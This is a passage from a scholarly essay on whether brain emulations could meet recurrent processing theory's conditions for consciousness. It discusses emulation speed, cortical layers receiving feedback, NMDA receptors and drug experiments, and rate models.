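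Light takes about four hours to reach Neptune. If the delays became that long but nothing else changed, each neuron's activity would fade within a fraction of a second, and signals from the other half of the brain would arrive hours too late. The neurons would have to slow down by the same factor as the signals. This does not refute Buonomano, whose argument is against integrated information theory and concerns what happens when someone blocks the beams. But his example shows that equal delays do not keep the signals' timing in proportion to the neurons' own speed.

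The risk is more realistic in distributed computing. If one machine calculates V1 and a faster one calculates V4, the modelled areas fall out of sync unless the faster machine waits. Simulations that make every part finish a step before any part begins the next avoid this, but they run only as fast as the slowest machine.

### Pausing the emulation and connecting it to the world

An operator can also stop the program between two steps, store the state and resume it an hour later without any model time passing. If she pauses halfway through a 100 ms exchange, the feedback still arrives at the right moment relative to the activity in V1, and the emulation has no trace of the gap in its memory.

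Pausing an emulation lengthens a kind of gap that already occurs at every time step. The equations fix the state of the model only at the start and end of each step, and what the processor does in between has no counterpart in the brain. Running at one twentieth of real time makes each of these gaps longer. Anyone who thinks that an hour's pause would interrupt an experience, while the ordinary gaps do not, has to explain how long a gap can be before it interrupts the experience.

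The scaling argument, however, depends on the input slowing down with the model, which is easy to arrange only in a simulated environment. Linssen and Koene also consider an emulation that acts through a robot body, possibly controlled over a wireless link. If that emulation ran at one twentieth of real time, a ball that takes one second to fly across a room would cross it in 50 ms of model time and land before the first signal from it reached V1.

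Masking would change too. If an ordinary screen showed a disc and then a ring 50 ms later, the gap would be only 2.5 ms in model time. The ring hardly hides the disc at such a short gap, so an experimenter might conclude that the emulation lacks the human pattern of masking, although she had not shown it the same stimulus. To repeat the human experiment, she would have to leave a second between the two. The longest interval in Michel and Doerig's example of the moving bars, 450 ms, would become 9 seconds.

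The emulation's speed also changes the effective delay of the links between it and its body. A wireless delay of 50 ms is negligible for the slow emulation, which experiences it (if it experiences anything) as 2.5 ms. For an emulation that runs twenty times faster than a brain, the same delay lasts one second of model time, and the body would feel very sluggish.

A slow emulation would also misjudge time. Buonomano told Middlebrooks that timing is a universal property of neural circuits, and he and his colleagues have trained slices of brain tissue to predict when a pulse of light will come. A faithful emulation of such tissue would learn intervals too, but in model time. If asked to wait ten seconds, the emulation running at one twentieth speed would wait more than three minutes and believe that ten seconds had passed. It would fail a real-time test even if its loops worked correctly.

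### Whether physical duration matters to experience

None of this settles whether a slow emulation has experiences at all, or how long they last. Hanson, and Linssen and Koene, treat speed as a practical matter and assume that emulations think and feel at whatever rate the hardware allows. The best argument for this view starts from the scaling result that an emulation passes through the same states, stores the same memories and gives the same reports at every speed. If experience disappeared at some speed, the emulation would still say that the tangerine looks orange, and none of the states that lead it to say so would have changed.

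An emulation's speed can also change by small amounts. Someone who thinks that an emulation is conscious at brain speed but not when it takes a million years to process a single glance has to explain what happens at the speeds in between. Experience either stops abruptly at some arbitrary speed or fades while the emulation's judgements about it stay exactly the same. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar argument about replacing neurons with silicon chips one at a time, and concluded that systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences.

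A critic can reply that the argument assumes what it should prove, because it treats two processes as having the same organisation when one is a million times slower, and speed may be part of the organisation. The critic can also point out that a defender of RPT who relies elsewhere on Lamme's distinction between access and experience cannot treat identical reports as conclusive here.

Some evidence suggests that experience takes a certain amount of time. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet stimulated the exposed cortex of patients during surgery and concluded that weak stimulation had to continue for about half a second before they felt anything. Lamme's appeal to processing that is extended in time and Kozuch's minimum duration also support this idea. But all of these findings come from brains, in which model time and physical time are the same. They are therefore equally compatible with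 experience needing 500 ms by the clock and with it needing a certain number of exchanges that happen to take 500 ms in living tissue.

An emulation would separate the two, but experimenting on the emulation would not settle the question, because it would give the same answers at every speed. The question therefore has to be settled by theory, and the four readings of RPT differ on it.

The functional reading most clearly supports the view that relative timing matters rather than absolute duration. Grouping the parts of a tangerine into one object is the same function whether it takes 200 ms or 4 seconds, provided the image remains available for that long. The dynamical reading also supports this view, as long as "the right time course" refers to the order and overlap of events inside the loop. A defender of the dynamical reading could insist that the loop must take as many milliseconds as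 it does in the brain, but she would then need to explain why physical duration matters when physical material does not, and Lamme's account of recurrence offers no such explanation.

On the wiring reading, an emulation needs physical loops, but their speed matters little, so neuromorphic hardware with such loops would qualify however slowly it ran. Buonomano criticizes integrated information theory, the best-known theory of causal structure, for being "space and time-independent". It is less clear whether a paused emulation would qualify, because a stopped machine keeps its connections but nothing passes along them.

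The claim that absolute duration matters fits best with the biological reading, and only with its stricter form. If experience is a process in living tissue, like digestion, then it has its own chemical rates, and a program that simulates it does not carry out that process, whatever its speed. A looser biological reading, which requires only modelled receptors, does not support the claim, because the modelled receptors slow down with the rest of the emulation.

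The speed at which an emulation runs may matter ethically even if it does not affect whether the emulation has experiences. Suppose an emulation running at one twentieth speed is in pain for an hour by the clock. In model time the pain lasts three minutes, and the emulation will remember three minutes of it. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that no available account of subjective duration makes it plausible that subjective duration, rather than clock time, determines how good or bad an experience is for someone. This challenges most people's first thought, which is that three minutes is the relevant figure because that is how long the pain lasted for the one who suffered it. If Mogensen is right, slowing an emulation down to save computing costs could make its pain worse without changing anything it feels or remembers from one moment to the next.

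## Which cortical layers receive feedback

Feedback reaches a cortical area at particular depths and after particular delays. The two-area loop that illustrated conduction delays left out depth because it represented each area with a single firing rate and added feedback to the input from the eyes. An emulator with limited computing power might model every area this way.

### Where the connections start and end

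Anatomists find out which neurons project to an area by injecting a dye into it. Axons that end there take up the dye and carry it back to their cell bodies. *Anatomy of hierarchy* (Markov, Vezoli and colleagues, 2013) used this method in 26 macaques, with injections in eleven areas.

Feedforward neurons mostly lie above layer 4, and their axons end mainly in layer 4 of the next area. Feedback neurons mostly lie below layer 4, and their axons end in the upper and deep layers of the lower area. According to *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex*, most feedback to macaque V1 comes from V2 and ends in layers 1, 2 and 5.

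This pattern has many exceptions. Close to half of the V2 neurons that project back to V1 lie in the upper layers. Their connections are precise and short-range, while those of the deep neurons are longer and more diffuse. Dye injected into V1 labelled a patch of deep neurons that was on average 12 times as large as the patch of upper ones. In rodents, feedforward axons end in the upper and deep layers as well as in layer 4, so only a lack of endings in layer 4 identifies feedback (*Visual cortical areas of the mouse*). Activity in the upper layers of mouse cortex therefore doesn't reliably show whether a signal is feedforward or feedback.

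Markov and colleagues also injected one dye into V1 and another into V4. In V2, which lies between them, fewer than 1% of the dyed neurons contained both. V2 therefore sends signals down to V1 and up to V4 through almost entirely separate neurons.

### Ranking areas by their layers

Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen used these layer patterns to rank the visual areas. If the axons from area A to area B have the feedforward pattern, B ranks above A. They looked for the ranking that broke this rule least often. A later analysis found about 150,000 rankings that fit their data equally well, because the rule determines which of two areas is higher but not by how many levels.

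Markov and colleagues estimated the hierarchical distance between areas from the share of projecting neurons that lie in the upper layers. This share is 89% for the connection from V1 to V5 and 27% for a connection from part of the inferotemporal cortex back to V4. They then calculated the levels that best predicted all the shares. The result largely agreed with the older hierarchy, although most positions were uncertain by one or two levels on a ten-level scale. The method worked poorly for several frontal, parietal and temporal areas.

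Area 8L, a frontal region involved in eye movements, ranked at the same level as V4. The upper layers contain 96% of the neurons that project from V4 to 8L and 60% of those that project from 8L to V4. By this measure the connections are feedforward in both directions, yet they form a loop. Recurrence in Lamme's sense therefore can't depend on whether a connection is anatomically classified as feedback.

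### Recordings from every layer at once

Experimenters record from all the layers by pushing a thin probe with many contacts straight down through the cortex. By comparing the voltages at neighbouring contacts, they can calculate where current flows into cells, usually a sign of excitatory input. Self, van Kerkoerle and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct Roles of the Cortical Layers of Area V1 in Figure-Ground Segregation*, did this in monkeys performing the textured-figure task. V1 first responded at 40 ms, in layers 4 and 6, which receive input from the thalamus. At about 70 ms, the figure's borders produced extra activity in upper layer 4 and the layers above it. About 30 ms later, input arrived in layers 1, 2 and 5, and the enhanced firing filled in the rest of the figure. This agrees with the lesion experiment, in which removing higher areas abolished the filling-in but spared the borders.

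Van Kerkoerle, Self and Roelfsema (2017), in *Layer-specificity in the effects of attention and working memory*, found much the same pattern in a different task. Two monkeys saw four curves and had to move their eyes to the end of the curve connected to their fixation point. The curves either stayed on the screen or disappeared after 150 ms, so that the monkeys had to trace the curve from memory. V1 neurons fired more if their receptive field lay on the relevant curve, even after it had vanished. In both versions, the extra firing was weaker in layer 4 than in the layers above and below it, and the extra current entered in layers 1 to 3 and layer 5.

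The extra current was about as large whether or not the curve was visible, but the extra firing was greater while it was visible. Feedback seems to affect a neuron's output more when the eyes are already driving that neuron. When the experimenters flashed a checkerboard over the remembered curve, the extra firing stopped, then returned about 200 ms after the checkerboard disappeared. They think higher areas stored the curve and restored the pattern in V1, though they acknowledge only causal experiments could prove it.

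These results help RPT by strengthening the case that late activity in V1 comes from feedback. But a similar pattern across the layers appears when an animal sees a figure, attends to a curve, or remembers a curve that is no longer there, and Lamme distinguishes seeing from attention and memory. The pattern may show that feedback has arrived, but it can't by itself show that the animal sees anything.

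A modeller also cannot assume that every area follows V1. *Laminar microcircuitry of visual cortex producing attention-associated electric fields* reports that in V4, attention increased firing most in the middle layers. *Distinct feedforward and feedback pathways for cell-type specific attention effects* (Spyropoulos, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) instead reports the largest increase in layers 2 and 3.

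### Separate rhythms for feedforward and feedback

Neuroscientists have proposed that feedforward and feedback signals also use different rhythms. Van Kerkoerle, Self and colleagues (2014), in *Alpha and gamma oscillations characterize feedback and feedforward processing*, found that fast gamma waves in monkey V1 started in layer 4 and spread up and down, while slower alpha waves travelled toward layer 4. Electrical stimulation supported the proposal, since pulses in V1 strengthened gamma in V4, and pulses in V4 strengthened alpha and beta, another slow rhythm, in V1. If the split were clean, someone building an emulation could tell a signal's direction from its frequency, and perhaps give the model two frequency channels instead of layers.

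Later recordings suggest this is too simple. In *Stimulus dependence of directed information exchange between cortical layers in macaque V1* (2022), Gieselmann, Thiele and van Rossum showed two monkeys striped patches between 0.5 and 15 degrees across. They inferred the direction of information flow by testing whether past activity in one layer improved predictions of activity in another. Small patches produced gamma mostly in the upper layers, as the proposal predicts. Large patches, which extend beyond a neuron's receptive field and should recruit more feedback, produced strong gamma of about 40 Hz that began in layer 5. With these large patches, alpha activity ran in the feedforward direction.

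Attention also complicates the link between rhythm and direction. Ferro, van Kempen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Directed information exchange between cortical layers in macaque V1 and V4* that attention strengthened signalling from V1 to V4 in every frequency band. Spyropoulos and colleagues also found that the gamma rhythm from V1 engaged only inhibitory neurons in layer 4 of V4, not the excitatory neurons that carry most signals onwards. The rhythms seem to depend on the stimulus as well as the direction of signalling, so an emulation with feedforward gamma and feedback alpha would match V1 in some conditions but not others.

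### Layers in human perception

Powerful brain scanners can roughly distinguish depths in human cortex. Lawrence, Norris and de Lange (2019), in *Dissociable laminar profiles of concurrent bottom-up and top-down modulation*, found that a stimulus's contrast affected the middle layers most, while attention to one of its features acted at other depths. Studies disagree about where feedback appears. *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* describes an experiment in which an illusory triangle activated the deep layers of V1, whereas *Feedback contribution to surface motion perception in the human early visual cortex* reports a top-down signal strongest near the surface. None of these experiments compared responses to the same stimulus when people saw it and when they missed it.

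The closest comparison comes from hearing. Fernandez Pujol, Blundon and Dykstra (2023), in *Laminar Specificity of the Auditory Perceptual Awareness Negativity*, modelled MEG signals from people listening for tones hidden among other sounds. Tones that people heard produced an extra signal between about 100 and 300 ms. The model reproduced this signal when given a second burst of input, at 169 ms, to the upper dendrites of the auditory cortex, which made layer 5 neurons fire in bursts. The result is suggestive, but the depth of the input is inferred from magnetic fields outside the head, and three alternative models fitted the response to heard tones only slightly less well, with errors of 0.70 to 0.80 against 0.65.

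### What one unit per area loses

A model with one unit for V1 and one for V4 can still contain a loop, but it is less clear whether its feedback can modulate a neuron, that is, change its response to a stimulus without making it fire when no stimulus is present. Merrikhi, Clark and colleagues (2017) found this kind of influence in monkeys in *Spatial working memory alters the efficacy of input to visual cortex*. During a memory task, input from a frontal area evoked no spikes in V4 or V5 on its own, but it increased the gain of their visual responses.

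Suppose the input from the eyes is 0, 10 or 20 units. The table gives the firing rate of a single unit at each input, first without feedback and then with it.

| How the unit combines its inputs | No stimulus (0) | Weak stimulus (10) | Strong stimulus (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 for feedback | 0 → 5 | 10 → 15 | 20 → 25 |
| Adds 5 for feedback, then subtracts a threshold of 8 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 7 | 12 → 17 |
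| Multiplies the input by 1.5 when feedback is present | 0 → 0 | 10 → 15 | 20 → 30 |

A unit that only adds its inputs fires when feedback arrives alone. A threshold prevents this, but feedback still adds the same amount to weak and strong responses, so it does not increase gain. Multiplication avoids both problems without any layers. A model without layers can therefore have modulating feedback, but only if the modeller writes the modulation in as a rule, because adding inputs does not produce it.

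The effect of feedback depends at least partly on where it lands. Larkum, Petro and colleagues (2018), in *A Perspective on Cortical Layering and Layer-Spanning Neuronal Elements*, argue that input to a layer acts through the part of the cell it reaches, since one neuron's dendrites can span several layers. A multiplication rule describes the outcome in some conditions but can fail in others. It predicts no response without a stimulus, yet V1 neurons on the remembered curve kept firing slightly more with nothing in their receptive fields, and the mouse neurons tested with plain grey disks responded to the surroundings. By Linssen and Koene's standard, the rule is closer to a statistical forecast than to an emulation.

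Two other problems are harder to fix within a single unit. First, a unit has one output, so the V2 unit must send the same signal to V1 and V4, whereas the real V2 uses separate neurons for each. Second, feedback alters the unit's only record of the stimulus. With the multiplication rule, a rate of 15 might mean a weaker input with feedback or an input of 15 without it. In the real V1, feedback changes layer 4 less, which can help later stages distinguish the two cases. Separate populations for the middle, upper and deep layers would largely fix both problems, and even a rate model can include them.

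### Dynamics and experience

Layers matter for the time course of activity. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Laminar Subnetworks of Response Suppression in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, found that fast suppression was strongest in layers 4C and 6, while slow suppression was three times stronger in layers 2/3 and 5. In slices of mouse V1, Olivas, Quintanar-Zilinskas and colleagues (2012), in *Laminar circuit organization and response modulation in mouse visual cortex*, stimulated one layer at a time and measured 24 ms for a response to spread from layer 4 to layer 2/3 and 38 ms from layer 5 to layer 2/3. These times may differ in a working brain, but they are longer than the 10 ms or so that feedback needs to reach the next area down. *Four concurrent feedforward and feedback networks with different roles* describes quick feedback through the upper layers and a later increase, at about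 150 ms, through the deep ones, which an emulation would blend if it merged the layers into a single unit.

To support the other claim, that layers matter for experience as such, an experiment would have to change only the layers that receive feedback, keep the loops, their timing and their perceptual function intact, and find that experience disappeared. Nobody has done this, and it may be impossible in a living brain. The recordings show which layers receive feedback in animals that see, but this pattern could just reflect how the cortex's wiring is organised.

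On the functional reading, an emulation can omit the layers if it separates figures from backgrounds without them. Some theories of vision suggest that it could. *Cortical Dynamics of Figure-Ground Separation* (Grossberg, 2016) describes how Stephen Grossberg's group first developed a theory of this process without specifying layers and later built a version with them. The model in *Neural dynamics of feedforward and feedback processing in figure-ground segregation* (Layton, Mingolla and Yazdanbakhsh, 2014) uses feedback and differences in the size and position of receptive fields, a mechanism that doesn't depend on depth in the cortex.

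On the wiring reading, layers have no special role either, since two physical units that act on each other already form a loop. On the dynamical reading, whether layers matter depends on how finely the theory describes the loop. If the relevant pattern is that V1 and V4 influence each other, one unit for each area is enough. If it is the pattern of influence among neurons, merging the layers would change it, so an emulation would need to keep them separate. Lamme has not specified the level of description. Kozuch's phrase "in the right way" leaves room for layers, but only if a defender of the theory has an independent reason to add them.

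The best candidate reason for an emulation to preserve which layers receive feedback comes from the biological reading of RPT. Fernandez Pujol and colleagues discuss two theories, dendritic integration theory and apical amplification theory, on which conscious perception arises when input to the upper dendrites of layer 5 neurons amplifies their response to sensory input. They suggest that this could be the cellular mechanism behind RPT. In mice, active calcium processes in these dendrites play a causal role in detecting whisker touches.

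This is a reason to preserve dendrites rather than layers. A model could reproduce the mechanism by giving each neuron a separate compartment for feedback, even if it ignored cortical depth. A model with six layers of point neurons would lack the mechanism, because point neurons have no dendrites. Human dendrites are longer than those of mice, and their upper parts are more electrically isolated from the cell body, so a calcium spike there is less likely to make the neuron fire. Copying the mouse mechanism into an emulation of human cortex might therefore give feedback too much influence.

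## NMDA receptors and feedback

According to theories about layer 5 dendrites, feedback matters because it amplifies a response already triggered by the eyes. The receptors on which feedback acts could themselves provide part of this amplification. Lamme mentions one kind, the NMDA receptor, when he lists what recurrent processing might do, and the biological reading of RPT relies heavily on it.

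### Fast and slow currents

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex release a chemical called glutamate, which binds to receptors on the receiving neuron. These receptors are proteins with a channel through the middle. When the channel opens, positive ions flow in and push the neuron's voltage towards the level at which it fires.

Most of these synapses contain both AMPA and NMDA receptors, in varying proportions. AMPA channels open almost immediately, and their current decays within a few milliseconds. The NMDA current builds up more slowly and decays with a time constant of about 100 ms, so about 61% of it remains 50 ms after a burst of feedback, when almost none of the AMPA current is left. Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues (2013), in *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception*, cite estimates that this slow decay makes the NMDA contribution to recurrent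 excitation at least twice the AMPA contribution. The slow decay also makes the timing of feedback less critical, since the effect of an early signal can last until a later one arrives.

NMDA channels have a second peculiarity. The inside of a resting neuron is about 65 millivolts (mV) negative relative to the outside, and this pulls magnesium ions from the surrounding fluid into the NMDA channels, where they block the current. If other inputs raise the neuron's voltage, the magnesium leaves. An NMDA channel therefore passes current only when glutamate has bound to it and the neuron is already partly excited. In 1990 Craig Jahr and Charles Stevens published a formula for the block that modellers still use:

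$$B(V) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{[\mathrm{Mg}]}{3.57}\,e^{-0.062\,V}}$$

Here $B(V)$ is the unblocked fraction, $V$ is the voltage in mV, and $[\mathrm{Mg}]$ is the magnesium concentration outside the cell in millimoles per litre (mM). If $[\mathrm{Mg}]$ is 1 mM, which is roughly right for the brain, the exponential at −65 mV is about 56, so $B = 1/(1 + 15.8)$, or 6%. At −40 mV the exponential is about 12, so $B = 1/(1 + 3.3)$, or 23%.

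The current also depends on how far the voltage is from 0 mV, where the flow through either kind of channel stops. As a neuron becomes more excited, each open channel passes less current. The table combines the two effects for a fixed amount of glutamate, with each current set to 1 at −65 mV.

| Voltage | NMDA channels unblocked | NMDA current | AMPA current |
|---|---|---|---|
| −65 mV | 6% | 1 | 1 |
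| −55 mV | 11% | 1.5 | 0.85 |
| −40 mV | 23% | 2.4 | 0.62 |

Suppose identical feedback reaches two V1 neurons, and the image is exciting only one of them. If the feedback acts through AMPA receptors, the excited neuron receives less current than its idle neighbour. If it acts through NMDA receptors, the excited neuron can receive more than twice as much. (A cell body seldom stays at −40 mV, because neurons usually fire before they get there, but the block depends on the voltage at the synapse, and a strongly driven stretch of dendrite can reach it.)

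This is close to the multiplication rule that a model with one unit per area needs for its feedback to modulate, but here the rule follows from how the channel works and doesn't have to be added. The multiplication is imperfect because the 6% that remains unblocked at rest lets feedback slightly affect a neuron with no visual input. That might explain the extra firing on the remembered curve, though the recordings don't show which receptors were responsible.

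### Blocking the receptors in monkeys

Self, Kooijmans, Lamme and colleagues (2012) tested the link between NMDA receptors and feedback in *Different glutamate receptors convey feedforward and recurrent processing in macaque V1*. They applied drugs to V1 and measured figure-ground modulation. CNQX, which blocks AMPA receptors, strongly reduced the neurons' response to the image but did not affect the modulation. Two NMDA blockers, APV and ifenprodil, reduced the modulation.

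The NMDA blocker APV slightly lowered the ordinary visual response, but ifenprodil, which blocks NMDA receptors that contain the NR2B subunit, raised it. The loss of modulation under ifenprodil therefore can't be a side effect of neurons firing less.

One part of the result does not fit easily with the magnesium block. With less AMPA current, the neurons should be at a lower voltage and have more of their NMDA channels blocked, so CNQX should have weakened the modulation too. Perhaps enough AMPA current survived, since the drug reduced the visual response without abolishing it. When Olivas and colleagues blocked AMPA receptors more completely in slices of mouse V1, signals stopped passing between layers. Blocking NMDA receptors only reduced the activity, by amounts that varied with layer and time.

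The monkeys in the 2012 experiment apparently still found the figures. Meuwese and colleagues explain that the drugs acted only on a small part of V1 and the figures were easy to see, so nobody expected the animals' behaviour to change. The experiment links NMDA receptors to a signal that accompanies seeing, but it does not show whether an animal without that signal would see anything different.

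Attention is also thought to reach V1 through feedback, so an NMDA blocker should weaken its effects as well. Herrero, Gieselmann and colleagues (2013), in *Attention-Induced Variance and Noise Correlation Reduction in Macaque V1*, trained two monkeys to watch for a faint change in contrast, either inside the recorded neurons' receptive fields or elsewhere. Attention raised the neurons' firing rates. APV lowered the rates overall, but in the 82 neurons analysed, the proportional boost from attention was no smaller. The same laboratory had earlier found that this boost depends on acetylcholine, a different chemical signal.

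Blocking NMDA receptors with APV did abolish two other effects of attention. Normally, attention makes a neuron's firing less variable from trial to trial and reduces the random fluctuations that neighbouring neurons share. APV also slowed the monkeys' reactions, but only when they were attending to the part of the screen that the treated neurons covered.

Herrero and colleagues suggest two reasons why their results disagree with the figure-ground experiment. The first is that Self's team injected its drugs at the border between layers 4 and 5, so neurons in the upper layers may have changed only because their inputs from below had changed, whereas Herrero's team released the drug within 20 to 40 micrometres of the electrode. The second is that feedback about figures may use different connections from feedback that carries attention. A difference in receptors between the two would give Lamme's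 distinction between seeing and attention a chemical basis. Herrero and colleagues say that this second explanation remains to be tested.

NMDA receptors aren't unique to feedback from higher areas either. *Functionally distinct NMDA receptors mediate horizontal connectivity within Layer 4* (1998) reports that in slices of mouse whisker cortex, neurons in layer 4, which feedback largely avoids, excited one another mostly through NMDA receptors. A single neuron had more than one type of NMDA receptor, and the types responded differently to voltage. Giving AMPA receptors to every feedforward connection and NMDA receptors to every feedback connection in an emulation would therefore simplify the biology considerably, as would using a single version of $B(V)$ throughout.

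### Ketamine in people

Meuwese's team, which included Lamme, tested whether blocking NMDA receptors affects perception itself. Sixteen volunteers received a low dose of the anaesthetic ketamine, which blocks these receptors, and a placebo two weeks before or after. They saw a field of horizontal lines in which three slanted lines formed either a row or a column, and had to say which. A mask appeared after 467 ms at first, and the delay was later shortened to as little as 66 ms. At the same time, the volunteers had to identify a letter, T or L, at the centre of the screen.

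Ketamine made people worse at both tasks, but it impaired their judgements about the lines significantly more. The impairment was about the same at long and short intervals, so it didn't come only from the hardest trials. People felt more sedated on ketamine, but those who felt most sedated were not the ones whose judgements suffered most.

This is some evidence that grouping separate lines into a shape depends on NMDA receptors. It is less specific than the monkey recordings, because ketamine reached the whole brain and also acts on other receptors. The experiment also had no measure that distinguished the feedforward sweep from recurrence. Finally, someone who can't tell whether three lines form a row or a column may still see the lines normally. Linton's argument uses this difference between judging and seeing.

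### Memantine and the illusory triangle

In *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, Samuel Noorman and his co-workers gave volunteers memantine, an NMDA blocker that is weaker than ketamine and has milder side effects, and recorded their EEG. Each volunteer took 20 mg on one day and a placebo on another, in random order and double-blind. The main task began about four hours after the pill, when the drug's level in the blood peaks. The analysis covered 29 men in the first experiment and 27 new people in the second.

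The pictures had three features that could vary independently. Three notched discs could line up to create an illusory triangle, three other shapes could line up without creating an illusion, and the whole picture could appear upside down, which changed the contrast in its upper and lower halves. The researchers trained a program to identify from EEG which version of a feature a person was looking at, which they call decoding. The training data came from a separate task that people did without any drug or just after swallowing the pill, long before memantine could reach its peak.

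In the first experiment, the program decoded contrast best at 86 ms after the picture appeared, the alignment of the other shapes at 242 ms and the illusion at 273 ms. The researchers treat these as markers of the feedforward sweep, horizontal connections and feedback, respectively. Timing alone is weak evidence for distinguishing the last two, because in the second experiment decoding of the illusion peaked at 266 ms, before alignment at 297 ms. The marker for the feedforward sweep is more secure, because masking barely affected the decoding of contrast in either experiment, while in the first it abolished the decoding of the other two features.

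Memantine made the illusion easier to decode, although the researchers had expected it to make decoding harder. In the first experiment, people looked for triangles in a rapid stream that contained two targets. For the first target, the improvement lasted from 211 to 352 ms, and decoding of contrast and alignment did not change significantly. For the second target, the drug improved decoding of the illusion only if no mask followed and the attentional blink had passed.

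Noorman's team worried that this pattern might have arisen because the illusion was the only feature people had to judge. In the second experiment, people therefore judged different features in different blocks of trials. Memantine again improved decoding of the illusion, but only when people were judging it and no mask followed. It had a weak effect on decoding of alignment and none on contrast. The researchers caution that their statistics don't establish that the effect depends on attention. In the first experiment, a masked illusion was impossible to decode with or without the drug, so no difference between the two conditions could appear.

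Volunteers detected the triangle no better on memantine than on the placebo. They were close to perfect without a mask and performed poorly with the strong mask of the first experiment, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also say the better decoding might be a by-product that does not improve perception.

They call their explanation of the result speculative. Memantine acts strongly on NMDA receptors on inhibitory neurons, outside the synapses. Blocking these receptors raises the level of acetylcholine, which in macaques makes neurons fire more strongly and less variably. A steadier signal is easier for a program to classify. Ketamine and memantine also affect different populations of NMDA receptors, and each acts on other receptors too. The two drugs have had opposite effects before, with ketamine weakening the brain's response to an unexpected sound and a single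 dose of memantine strengthening it.

If this explanation is right, the experiments show that a drug acting on NMDA receptors can change the late signal, perhaps indirectly through inhibition and acetylcholine, but not that feedback needs these receptors. Noorman's thesis, *The role of recurrent processing and NMDA receptor functioning* (2025), makes the stronger claim that conscious perception depends on recurrent processing, which relies on NMDA receptors. The memantine results are weak support for the second part of that claim, because memantine blocks some of these receptors but strengthened the supposed marker of feedback and left what people could detect unchanged.

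### The molecule and its current

Even if experience depends on NMDA receptors, someone building an emulation still has to know which of the receptors' properties matter. Experiments with blockers can't show which ones do, because a blocker stops both the current and whatever the current sets off inside the cell.

On a strict biological reading, experience requires the NMDA receptor protein itself, so no program could have it. Physiologists can already supply the receptor's current without the protein on a small scale, using a technique called dynamic clamp. A computer reads a living neuron's voltage, calculates the current that a missing receptor would have passed, and injects it. Suppose someone could do this at every NMDA synapse in a person's visual cortex, which is far beyond existing technology, and could also reproduce the chemistry that follows. Chalmers's argument about replacing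 neurons with silicon chips would then apply to the person's receptors, and none of the drug experiments gives a reason to think that the person's experience would change.

The current is a more plausible requirement, and it is easy to model:

$$I = g\,s(t)\,B(V)\,(0 - V)$$

Here $g$ is the strength of the synapse. When a spike arrives, $s$ jumps and then decays over about 100 ms, which makes the current slow. $B(V)$ makes the current depend on voltage. A point-neuron spiking model can include all these terms because it calculates each neuron's voltage at every step.

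A point-neuron model has only one voltage per neuron. In a real neuron the voltage varies along the dendrites, and a synapse on a distant branch is affected by the voltage of that branch. Feedback in a point-neuron model would be amplified whenever the neuron as a whole was active, while in a neuron with dendrites it might be amplified only if other inputs were exciting the same branch. If grouping features into objects depends on amplifying particular combinations of inputs, a point-neuron model could group the features differently.

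The values that go into the equation are harder to obtain than the equation itself. At a magnesium concentration of 0.5 mM, 11% of the channels would be unblocked at −65 mV, nearly double the figure for 1 mM. The mix of AMPA and NMDA receptors varies between synapses, as do the types of NMDA receptor, and the contrast between APV and ifenprodil suggests that blocking different types can have quite different effects. A scan of the wiring alone would not supply the magnesium concentration or the mix and types of receptor at each synapse.

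On the dynamical reading, the NMDA current matters because it shapes the time course of the loop and determines which neurons the feedback can influence. Anything else with the same effects would do, including a rule in a program. On the functional reading, the emulation need not reproduce even these effects, as long as it still separates figures from backgrounds.

### Learning as the missing ingredient

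Lamme is interested in the receptor as much for its role in learning as for its role in amplification. When an NMDA channel opens, calcium enters the cell, and enough calcium starts reactions that can strengthen the synapse for hours or longer. The channel opens only if the sending neuron has released glutamate while the receiving neuron is excited, so the synapses that grow stronger are those between neurons that were active together. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that learning works roughly this way.

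Lamme suggested in a 2006 paper that recurrent processing may be set apart by its tendency to open NMDA channels and change synapses. During the feedforward sweep, activity passes through each stage quickly. In a loop, neurons in lower and higher areas are active at the same time and keep exciting one another, which favors both effects.

The proposal that experience requires synaptic change would help RPT explain why a loop should produce experience when a one-way signal does not, which it otherwise leaves open. It would also help against the argument that a network without loops can do whatever a network with loops does, since that argument is harder to make about a network that keeps changing as it runs. But it would make a common modelling shortcut much more serious. Modellers often fix the strength of every synapse before a simulation starts, to save computation. If two copies of an emulation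 looked at a tangerine for 300 ms, one with fixed synapses and one that could learn, the learning copy's synapses would hardly change in that time. Both copies would go through almost the same activity and give the same answers, but only the learning copy would experience the tangerine if the proposal is right.

It is hard to believe that the learning copy sees and the fixed copy does not, because the changes in the learning copy mostly affect what it does later. A defender could say that the entry of calcium that starts the process matters, not the finished change. But then an emulator could add a variable to the fixed copy that rose and fell as calcium does and influenced nothing else in the model. It would be strange if this turned an emulation that sees nothing into one that sees.

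NMDA receptors also strengthen synapses in slices of brain tissue kept alive in a dish, and few people think that a slice has experiences. So synaptic change could be sufficient only together with the background conditions that RPT already assumes. There is also no evidence that it is necessary. To check whether memantine had altered learning, Noorman's team divided each experiment into four periods and compared how well people detected the illusion in each. They found no difference between the drug and the placebo. To test Lamme's suggestion, an experimenter would have to stop synapses in the visual cortex from changing without disturbing the feedback, and then ask people what they saw. Blocking NMDA receptors can't do this because it also interferes with the feedback current.

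## Whether a firing-rate model could qualify

The equation for the NMDA current uses each neuron's voltage at every moment. Rate models have only average firing rates, with no voltages or spikes, so they take less computation. They can still contain every loop between cortical areas. If such a model satisfies RPT, an emulation could have experiences on much less powerful hardware than a network of spiking neurons needs.

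### Deriving a rate from spikes

Take a population of $N$ similar neurons in V1, each of which sends its spikes to all the others. Let $S_j(t)$ stand for the spikes of neuron $j$ over time, and let each spike add a small amount $w/N$ to the input of the other neurons after a delay $d$. If $I(t)$ is the input from the eyes, the total input to any neuron is

$$h(t) = I(t) + \frac{w}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j(t-d)$$

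If the neurons fire independently, their irregularities largely cancel in the sum. Suppose 1,000 neurons each fire 10 spikes per second. In any 10 ms they produce about 100 spikes, give or take 10, so the total varies by about 10%. With 100,000 neurons the variation drops to 1%. As $N$ grows, the sum approaches a smooth average rate $r(t)$, and every neuron receives the same input, $I + w\,r(t-d)$. *Physical blowups via buffered time change in a mean-field neural network* (2025) explains that in this limit the effect of any single spike shrinks towards zero and neurons interact only through the population's average rate.

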